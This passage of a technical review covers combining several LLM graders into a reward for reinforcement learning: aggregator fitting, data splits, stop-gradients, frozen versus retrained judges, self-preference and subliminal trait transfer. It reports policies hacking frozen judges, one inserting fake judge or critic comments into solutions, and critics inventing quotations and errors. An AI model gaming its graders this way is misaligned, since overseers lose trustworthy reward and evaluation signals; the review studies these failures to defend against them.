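| PKU, safer answer | 71.7% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
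| Stanford Human Preferences | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

CARE-Tensor beat the mean on every dataset, while CARE-SVD did worse than the mean on three and Dawid and Skene's method did worse on four. On six other datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD's average error was 5% to 33% lower than the mean's. The largest reduction that Zhao and colleagues highlight, 26.8%, is relative to majority voting. The reduction relative to the mean on the same dataset was about 9%.

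These methods still need some labels. Zhao and colleagues chose CARE's settings using a labelled 15% of the data, and Sun and colleagues used 250 labelled examples. *VoirDire* (2026) calibrates judges on pairs of answers that differ in something irrelevant to quality. It makes these pairs without labels but also relies on a validation set for tuning.

CARE also doesn't get around Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. It adds an assumption that can be false. In a simulation where a hidden influence other than quality explained most of the agreement between judges, CARE-SVD did no better than chance. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but the researchers had given it the correct grouping of the judges and a few labels to tell quality from the other influence. Answers from a policy that has already learned to please judges could easily create this situation, since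 length or tone might explain more of the scores than quality does.

A modest number of labels can reveal shared errors that can't be detected from the graders' agreement alone. On the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51% of the errors were false verdicts of "contradiction", although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct answers. An aggregator fitted on labels could learn to give less weight to a unanimous verdict of "contradiction", whereas a method that learns only from agreement would treat that verdict as especially reliable.

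### Testing on answers to the same prompt

In both best-of-K and GRPO, an answer competes only with other answers to the same prompt. An aggregator can predict quality well across a whole dataset and still fail at this. Take two prompts with two answers each:

| | True quality | Aggregator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, answer 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy prompt, answer 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Hard prompt, answer 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
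| Hard prompt, answer 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation between quality and score is 0.95, but the aggregator gives the worse answer the higher score both times. It has learned which prompt is easy, which doesn't help with choosing an answer.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each and GPT-5 as the judge. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer the judge scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would have given. About 81% of the variance in the reference scores was between prompts, which can't affect the choice among answers to a single prompt. The judge also gave the same score to both answers in two thirds of the pairs it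 should have scored differently.

Easy comparisons hide a judge's weakness at telling similar answers apart. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the data, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at this. The test answers should therefore be about as similar to each other as the answers the policy will produce for a single prompt. On this dataset, reaching half of the possible improvement would take a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.4.

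Fitting a curve from scores to labels doesn't solve the problem. A curve that only rises keeps the answers in the same order. Across five judges, such curves increased the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the quality of the chosen answers almost unchanged. A more flexible fit with more features reduced the share of pairs that the GPT-5 judge ordered correctly from 66.3% to 58.8%, apparently because it had learned patterns that didn't hold outside the data it was fitted on. An aggregator of several graders can reorder answers, so fitting it may help, but a higher overall correlation is not evidence that it has.

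It is better to fit the aggregator on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developer trains it like a reward model, but with the graders' scores as input instead of text, so that the difference between its scores for two answers predicts how often people prefer the first. Differences between prompts cancel out. The final test is the share of unseen pairs that the aggregator orders correctly. Sprejer and colleagues instead minimised the squared error over individual answers, so their gain in R² may come partly from predicting which prompts are easy.

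The judges themselves can also compare answers directly, which raised the achieved improvement from 21% to 61% in Landesberg's test with pairs. But in smaller tests with four answers per prompt, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. With GPT-4.1-mini, comparing pairs achieved 12% and separate scoring 26%. With GPT-5, the figures were 69% and 80%. The better format seems to depend on the judge and the task.

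### Which data to keep apart

A careful developer needs four sets of prompts, one each for tuning the graders, fitting the aggregator, training the policy and checking the result. The split has to be by prompt, with all the answers to a prompt in the same set. If near-copies of a prompt end up in different sets, the separation exists only on paper. Each kind of reuse creates its own leak:

| Reuse | Consequence |
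|---|---|
| Fitting the aggregator on the graders' tuning data | A grader that has memorised its tuning data looks more reliable than it is and gets too much weight. |
| Training the policy on the aggregator's fitting prompts | The aggregator may be unusually accurate on these prompts, so its accuracy during the run says little about other prompts. |
| Checking on data that shaped the graders or the aggregator | Mistakes in those labels have also shaped the reward, so the check counts them as correct. |
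| Checking on the policy's training prompts | The policy may have learned good answers to these prompts without improving on new ones. |

For example, suppose a reward model orders 99% of its own training pairs correctly but only 70% of new pairs, while an LLM judge that has never seen the training pairs orders 75% of each set correctly. An aggregator fitted on the training pairs would rely almost entirely on the reward model, although the judge is more accurate on new pairs.

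Repeated testing can also leak information. Suppose a developer compares ten aggregators on 400 pairs, and each aggregator's true accuracy is 70%. Each result has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the ten results vary independently, the best will look about 3.5 points better than it is. Versions of the same aggregator usually make similar mistakes, which reduces the exaggeration. The developer should still choose between them on a separate part of the fitting data and use the final set only once. Tuning can mislead by far more than this. One judge prompt scored 80% on its tuning set and 51.9% on the full suite.

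### When the policy's answers change

Even a perfect split tests the aggregator only on answers that existed when the developer fitted it. The aggregator receives only the graders' scores, so it must treat answers with identical scores the same way. Suppose that before training, 95% of the answers with top marks from every grader were good. The aggregator correctly gives such answers about 0.95. If the policy then learns to produce a kind of wrong answer that gets top marks from every grader, the share of top-scoring answers that are good might fall to 20%, but the frozen aggregator would still give them 0.95. Refitting it during the run could lower that number for good and bad answers alike, but would also let the policy's outputs influence the aggregator.

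The graders' errors also depend on whose answers they grade. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. They recommend using true labels to correct the results for each pair of model and judge. A policy that improves during training is effectively a series of different models, so a correction that suits the first may not suit the last.

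A change of data source can remove the benefit of fitting. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses a trained model to assemble a jury, and tests it on summaries from sources left out of the training data. On one source, the trained jury's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.70, compared with 0.64 for a fixed jury. On another, the trained jury scored 0.63 and the fixed jury 0.68. These summaries were not designed to score well, whereas training a policy against an aggregator favours whatever the aggregator overrates. Neither Sprejer and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against their aggregators, so there is no direct evidence of how long the advantage over a plain mean would last.

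Qualities that hardly vary in the fitting data are a particular risk, because the aggregator may learn to give them little weight. In Sprejer and colleagues' GAM, the harmlessness judge was among the least important of the ten judges, which they call concerning. They measured importance by statistical significance, so the result may only mean that few of the answers were harmful. Even so, a policy trained on such an aggregator could become harmful while losing almost no reward. The developer can add harmful answers to the fitting data, or leave harmlessness out of the fit and require it for any reward.

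The same applies to other faults that the starting policy rarely shows. The disposable copies from Li and colleagues' trial runs, each trained on a single grader, are a convenient source of examples. Labelling some of their outputs would help the aggregator learn how each grader can be exploited. But a copy trained on one grader isn't rewarded for fooling the others, so these examples would probably include few answers that fool the whole panel.

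## Stopping training signals between the aggregator, the graders and the policy

Whether a fitted aggregator stays frozen depends on the training code. Training libraries record how each computed value depends on the parameters, then use that record to calculate how to adjust them. If the record includes the aggregator's or graders' parameters, a training step meant to update only the policy can change them too.

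### What a stop-gradient does

Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the aggregator's. The objective is the expected aggregate score,

J(θ, φ) = E[R_φ(x, y)],

where the policy draws answer y to prompt x with probability π_θ(y | x). For one prompt, this expectation is the sum of π_θ(y | x) · R_φ(x, y) over all possible answers. Only the probabilities depend on θ. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

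∇θ J = E[R_φ(x, y) · ∇θ log π_θ(y | x)].

The reward is already a constant for θ here, so a stop-gradient makes no difference to the policy's step.

But the same objective also has a gradient with respect to φ. Suppose the aggregator is a weighted average of the graders' scores, with softmax weights wᵢ = e^φᵢ / Σⱼ e^φⱼ, which are always positive and add up to 1. Raising φᵢ increases wᵢ at a rate of wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) and reduces every other weight wⱼ at a rate of wᵢwⱼ. If r̄ᵢ is grader i's average score on the policy's answers, adding up these effects gives

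∂J/∂φᵢ = wᵢ (r̄ᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ r̄ⱼ).

A grader therefore gains weight if it scores more generously than the weighted average. Here is the result for three graders that start with equal weights, after ten training steps with a step size of 1:

| Grader | Average score | First gradient | Weight after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.69 |
| Moderate | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Strict | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.11 |

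This inflation raises the average reward from 0.60 to 0.77. With more steps, the average approaches 0.9 as all the weight shifts to the lenient grader. The formula doesn't include accuracy, so this happens even if the lenient grader approves everything.

Putting the scores on a common scale only postpones the problem. If every grader's average score starts at zero, the first gradients are zero too. But as the policy trains, weight moves to the grader whose average has risen most, which may well be the easiest to exploit.

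A stop-gradient returns a number unchanged but sets its derivative to zero. Applying it to R_φ makes the gradient for φ zero without changing the policy's gradient.

Real training code usually minimises −Σ Aₖ log π(yₖ | x) instead of working with J directly. If the developer forgets the stop-gradient on the advantages Aₖ, the aggregator changes in a different way. Under GRPO without division by the standard deviation, φᵢ moves in proportion to

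wᵢ · Cov(rᵢ − R, log π),

where the covariance is across the answers in a group. Weight moves towards graders that favour the answers the policy already finds likely, so the aggregator increasingly confirms the policy's habits. This can't happen if the graders and the aggregator run on separate servers that return only numbers, because the training library then has no record of how they produced the scores.

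### Graders that share weights with the policy

To save memory, a developer might let the policy grade its own answers, or attach a small scoring layer to the policy's network. The reward then depends on θ, and the policy's gradient gains a second term:

∇θ J = E[R_θ(x, y) · ∇θ log π_θ(y | x)] + E[∇θ R_θ(x, y)].

The second term raises the scores of existing answers without improving them. A stop-gradient removes that term, but the first term still changes θ, and any change in θ changes the grader. For example, suppose a frozen scoring layer doubles a value it reads from the policy's network. If a policy update raises that value from 0.3 to 0.4 for some answer, the same answer's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

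*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) fits a small readout layer to a language model's internal states. It warns that after the layer's weights are frozen, its calibration and even its meaning can drift as the network beneath it changes.

The grader therefore needs its own frozen copy of the whole network. This needn't double memory use. If training changes only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the original model, switching the adapter off restores the original model for grading. Rentschler and Roberts' self-grading run, in which accuracy collapsed, used the policy's current weights. A frozen copy would have kept the grading standard fixed, but would still have had the starting model's blind spots.

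### Training through a frozen grader

Freezing a grader's parameters doesn't prevent the training library from calculating how the score depends on the grader's *input*. If the policy's output y is a continuous function of θ, the chain rule gives

∇θ r(y) = (∂r/∂y) · (∂y/∂θ).

The grader's parameters are constants in this formula, but the policy still receives a gradient through the grader. That gradient shows which small change to each part of the output would raise the score. Attackers use the same information to fool image classifiers with barely visible changes. An ordinary policy gradient provides much less information because it uses only one number per answer.

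Sampling text normally blocks gradients from the grader to the policy, because switching from one word to another is not a smooth change. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* lists ways around this, such as using a smooth approximation of the choice or letting the model reason in continuous vectors instead of words. Image generators' outputs are already continuous. In all these cases, freezing the grader's parameters is not enough to block the gradients, so the developer also has to detach the output from the gradient record before passing it to the grader.

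The following code closes all three routes:

```
graders    = frozen copies that share no weights with the policy
aggregator = frozen copy of the fitted aggregator
optimiser  = new optimiser for policy.parameters only

for each batch of prompts:
    answers = sample(policy, prompts)

    with gradient recording off:
        scores     = [grade(prompts, answers) for grade in graders]
        rewards    = aggregator(scores)
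        advantages = rewards - group_mean(rewards)

    loss = -mean(advantages * log_prob(policy, answers))
    optimiser.step(loss)
```

Turning off gradient recording for the whole scoring step is safer than marking individual parameters as frozen, because it also stops gradients from flowing back through the output. The optimiser should receive only the policy's parameters, because many optimisers apply weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step and can change an aggregator even when its gradient is zero.

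### How far a policy can fool a frozen judge

Correct code doesn't stop the policy from finding errors that the graders already make. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on school mathematics problems. The reward came from a frozen judge that read the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved 33% of the held-out problems before this training. After 150 steps, the results were:

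| Frozen judge | Answers accepted, before and after | Problems solved, after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 60% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% |
| None, exact answers as reward | – | 32% |

Judges that were better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones at the start tended to be harder to fool. Even the best judge in the table accepted about 47% of the wrong answers written late in training, up from 16% at the start. In another run, it accepted an otherwise sound solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41 at the end.

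The smaller policy didn't clearly improve even with exact answers as the reward, so its lack of progress under the best judge may not be due to the judge. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy is more informative because exact answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points. No judge raised its average accuracy by more than 4 points at any checkpoint. A KL penalty, which wasn't used, might have slowed the decline under the weaker judges.

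### Adding a critic to a frozen judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the judge frozen and changed its input. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The researchers wanted to imitate a developer who uses an older model to grade a newer one.

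In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the policy also acted as a critic that read the solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's. Training updated the policy in both roles but never the judge. In a comparison run, an exact check of the final answer replaced the judge.

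To measure the judge, Kenton and colleagues compared its verdicts with the known answers using the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). If TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and correct solutions it rejects, then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and random verdicts give an MCC of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of them along with 10 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.63. If it later accepts all 70 correct solutions and 27 of the 30 wrong ones, the MCC drops to 0.27. The share of right verdicts falls only from 85% to 73%, which understates how much worse the judge has become at detecting mistakes.

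| | Peak validation accuracy | Judge's MCC | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell steadily | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer | Stayed near the peak |
| Exact answers | 77.3% | – | Levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between the baseline and exact answers. The difference in peak accuracy is small. Stability after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

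In the baseline, the policy learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver in the debate runs didn't learn to insert such comments, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

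When critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed, so the main runs limited critiques to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in under fifty words. Its verdicts lost accuracy more slowly with a critic than without one, and more slowly still when the solver could reply to the critic. But with this judge, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. A developer who adds a critic therefore has to check whether the critic, as well as the policy, is misleading the judge.

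The comparison has some weaknesses. Debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so part of the judge's longer stability may reflect slower training. The researchers pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs, which used different word limits and prompts. They put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge this figure is too confident because it treats several answers to one question as independent.

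Preliminary runs with a frozen critic matched the baseline or did worse. Keeping the judge fixed worked only when another part of the system adapted to the policy. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something is added to prevent it. The alternative is to let the source of reward change during training.

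### Retraining a reward model on checked answers

*Cooper* updates the reward model at every training step, after updating the policy. Each update needs pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question. The rule-based program Math-Verify checks the policy's latest answers against the known solution, and *Cooper* randomly picks one that passes. An assistant language model then rewrites this answer to reach a wrong result. If Math-Verify accepts the rewritten version, the assistant tries again. If no valid pair results, *Cooper* leaves the question out of the update.

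*Cooper* doesn't use the policy's rejected answers as wrong examples, because Math-Verify often rejects correct answers in unusual formats. In a test, Math-Verify accepted 360 answers, of which 345 were correct, but 204 of the 738 answers it rejected were also correct. A reward model trained on those rejections would have learned to mark down correct answers. Creating wrong examples by deliberately spoiling correct answers makes this mistake less likely, although Math-Verify's rejection only weakly confirms that a spoiled answer is wrong.

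The reward model learns by minimising

−log σ(R(correct) − R(wrong)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Only the difference between the two scores counts, so this is quite different from training an aggregator to raise the average reward, as the three graders from the earlier example show. Suppose they give the following scores to one correct and one wrong answer:

| Grader | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Average | Gradient for raising the reward | Gradient for separating the pair |
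|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.03 |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.10 | +0.03 |

Let dᵢ be grader i's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, and let Δ be the weighted average of these differences. Training on the pair changes φᵢ by the step size times (1 − σ(Δ)) · wᵢ · (dᵢ − Δ). With equal weights, Δ is 0.2, and weight moves to the strict grader because it separates the two answers best. The gradient has the opposite sign from before only because somebody knew which answer was correct. With the labels reversed, the same training would move weight to the lenient grader.

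*Cooper* compares the retrained reward model with a fixed one and with Math-Verify alone. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None, before training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Retrained reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(For the fixed reward model on Qwen, *Cooper* prints an average of 38.9%, which doesn't match the five scores beside it.)

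With the fixed reward model, accuracy on one benchmark dropped sharply around step 120, from 58% to below 52%, while the reward rose to nearly 1. With retraining, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The fixed reward model gave these inflated scores even though it was given the correct answer to every question.

Retraining clearly prevented the collapse, but it beat Math-Verify alone by only about half a point. A developer who already has an exact checker for every training question would gain little from adding the reward model. The method would be more useful if a checker covered only some questions and the retrained reward model stayed reliable on the rest, but *Cooper* did not test this.

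It's also unclear why retraining works so well. The reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed near 90%, and the wrong answers in the training pairs were rewritten answers, not the policy's own successful tricks. The updates may have helped the reward model score answers in the policy's current style. They may also have changed the reward often enough that no trick kept working for long.

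### The risks of freezing and updating

A frozen grader can become miscalibrated even if it still ranks answers well. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) repeatedly tested a frozen critic on the answers of policies in training. In healthy runs, its ranking stayed about as accurate, but the best cut-off between good and bad answers varied between 0.33 and 0.64, while the critic's actual cut-off stayed at 0.52. A general shift in scores does little harm to GRPO, but it changes which answers pass a gate that gives a bonus above a fixed score.

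Updating a reward model is riskier when its labels come from the reward the policy is already exploiting. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) trained agents in simulated environments that sometimes gave extra reward for hacking. A reward model that kept learning from all the rewards would have learned to reward hacking too. Freezing the model early avoided this, and worked well if the early data already reflected the true goal. But in one run the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, and true performance collapsed.

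Wang and colleagues report in their survey that language models often fail to become reliable judges when they learn only from rewards they generate themselves, and conclude that human preference data is still necessary. They also describe adversarial methods, which train the reward model against the policy's latest outputs. These methods reduce the need for new human labels at every step but still require some outside information about what a good answer looks like.

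Even well-labelled updates make training harder to interpret. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models for chemistry, froze its judge partly for this reason. A changing judge could have destabilised training, and it would have been unclear whether the policy improved because of the new objective or because the two models were trained together.

A repaired reward can also fail again under longer training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on corrected reward functions. Most continued to work, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training the new policy for about as many steps as the repair used. A developer who wants a longer run should therefore test the repaired aggregator over that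 length too.

Some methods adapt the reward without fitting it to new labels. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a controller that measures how much each component of the reward model contributes and shifts weight back to the others if one starts to dominate. Scores on a chat benchmark continued to improve with the controller, but without it they fell by 8 to 9 points between the second and fifth passes through the data. Because the controller does not shift weight toward whichever component gives the highest scores, it avoids the inflation that comes from training weights to raise the reward. However, it cannot detect whether the dominant component is the accurate one.

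In Baldo and colleagues' method, the reward model also stays fixed and only the penalties change. The model that proposes penalties focuses on answers with a positive advantage, because training makes those more common. Another component drops penalties that the policy no longer triggers. This keeps the list short, but a behavior could return once its penalty is gone.

A reasonable compromise for most developers is to freeze the graders and the aggregator for a set number of steps, then pause to update them. During the pause, people or an exact checker label some of the policy's recent outputs, including any that routine checks have flagged. The developer refits the aggregator on some of these labels and compares it with the old one on the rest. Rewards stay comparable between pauses, and the labels don't depend on the graders being updated. However, the policy can exploit an error until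 the next pause, so the intervals should be short enough to limit the damage.

When a grader is replaced, the components that depend on it can sometimes stay the same. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses a safety judge that can pass responses to a second judge when its confidence falls below a threshold. When the first judge changes, the protocol tests the old threshold against a rule fixed beforehand and selects a new one only if the old one fails. The same approach would suit an aggregator's weights, since every unnecessary refit is another chance to choose weights that happen to inflate the current policy's scores.

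## Leaks through shared models and training data

Correct training code can't remove what the policy and the graders had in common before the run. The policy and a grader may share a base model, the policy may have been trained on text written by the grader's model family, or the grader may have been trained on an earlier policy's outputs. In each case, the grader may overlook the policy's mistakes or reward its style.

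The damage depends on how the developer uses the scores. In GRPO, if a judge adds 0.1 to any answer in its own family's style and all the policy's answers have that style, the bonus cancels out. If only two of four answers have it, those two gain 0.05 of advantage and the others lose 0.05, so the policy drifts towards the style. When the developer uses the judge to compare the policy with another company's model, the bonus counts in full.

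### Do judges favour their own answers?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied *self-preference*, a language model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones from other sources. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries of news articles with summaries by the other two models and by people. All three favoured their own. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from the rest 73.5% of the time, and after training on 500 examples the other two could do so more than 90% of the time. Among the differently trained versions, those that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly. This suggested that recognition causes the preference, although the researchers noted that a correlation doesn't prove it.

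The experiment had no independent measure of which summary was better, so some of the preference may have been deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers could be checked. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others. In mathematics, when only one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its choice was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

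The second figure may overstate self-preference, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Averaging the judge's voting probabilities, they found that Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong solutions with a probability of 54% and other models' wrong solutions with a probability of 34%. Only the difference of 20 percentage points is self-preference, and it is based on just 20 problems.

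Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. The 2024 result on summaries did not hold under the control, with GPT-4 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this correction depends on another model's judgments.

Most of these wrong verdicts therefore come from the grader's limited ability at the task rather than favouritism. Replacing a related grader with an unrelated one of the same ability would leave most of them in place, so a more capable grader should help more.

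### Judges that favour their students

A judge can also favour a model that has learned from text the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then asked all three large models to judge the fine-tuned copies against one another.

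The *preference leakage score* measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its teacher and 40% under the other judge, its average win rate is 50% and its excess over that average is 60/50 − 1 = 20%. The score for a pair of judges is the mean of the two students' excesses.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The large scores all involved Gemini, and the pattern was the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. GPT-4o and Llama may rate similar answers highly, in which case each would be unlikely to rate its own student much higher than the other's.

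The researchers then varied how closely the source of the training text was related to the judge, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students:

| Source of the student's training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's text | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

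The second row is the most awkward for a developer because the bias barely shrank even though the student had never seen text from the judge, only text from one of the judge's earlier students. Company names are a poor guide by comparison, since two models from the same company may have little effect on each other's verdicts, and models from different companies may be linked through their training text.

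The judges mostly did no better than chance when asked to identify their students' answers, so this bias doesn't seem to depend on a judge recognizing its student's work. The text did carry traces of its source, since a small classifier could identify which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

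The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teacher supplied only preferences. The researchers first trained students on human-written text, then trained them on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, using direct preference optimisation. A reward also conveys preferences but no text, so the 5.2% figure is probably the better guide to a related judge's effect during reinforcement learning. The larger figure applies to the supervised training that often comes first.

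### Traits hidden in unrelated text

Checking the training text for obvious signs of its source may not be enough. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from text unrelated to it. In the standard design, researchers tell a teacher model in its prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may now say "cat". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this design.

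Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on a common base model. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), it covers a single gradient step and requires teacher and student to start from the same parameters. The reasoning can be sketched in a few lines. Suppose the teacher has moved from the shared starting point by a small step Δ, which changes its output on some text by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output, it moves by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two movements is

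Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If Δ was a gradient step that strengthened a trait, then to a first approximation the student's step can't weaken that trait. When the two models start from different parameters, they have different matrices J and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument also applies better to a retrained teacher than to one that only follows a prompt.

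The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to the model's frozen weights. The rank of that product limits how complex the change can be. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The Qwen model named wolves in 9% of its answers before training, and afterwards in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. When the researchers removed the system prompt for the test, the share never exceeded about 13%. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

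Later work complicates the claim that LoRA causes the transfer. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) achieved transfer without LoRA by using a stronger method of biasing the teacher. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is usually absent when all weights are trained, but that either LoRA or an explicit penalty can produce strong transfer. This is inconvenient because developers use adapters and penalties to keep a model close to its starting point.

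Using a different base model does not fully prevent leaks. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* describes experiments in which a dataset of concise answers carried biases from one model family to another, and none of the defences tested could reliably detect them.

All of these experiments train a student to imitate text, and none shows subliminal learning through a reward. A grader that returns one number per answer passes on far less information than text does. The danger lies in the stages before the reward, when developers fine-tune the policy on answers from models related to the grader, or train a judge to imitate an earlier policy with the same base model.

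### What a policy inherits from a judge's verdicts

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (November 2026), Yue and Vance examined what passes through a reward. In 814 reinforcement learning runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run used 750 training questions, and they tested the trained models on different questions.

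At their ordinary threshold, judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted an answer only if it put the probability that the answer was correct above 0.98. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it put that probability at 0.96.

The training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that Llama had answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. Llama was then tested on former-state capitals that had not appeared in training. It refused to name 98% of the ones it could name before, but still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals. Training had not erased the knowledge, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of those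 it had refused to name.

To show that the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's decisions and changed only those twelve. At a more lenient setting, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of unseen former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. The policies also became more extreme than their judges, with Llama refusing 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted.

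Errors about single answers behaved quite differently:

| Verdicts during training | Effect on the training questions | Effect on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| A judge accepts its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges do | 34 points more often | 3 points more often |
| A grader accepts wrong answers by an arbitrary formula | Accepts 83–85% of its policy's wrong answers | Accepts 35–36%, which is chance |
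| A judge rejects correct capitals of former states | 11 of 12 rejected | 98% refused |

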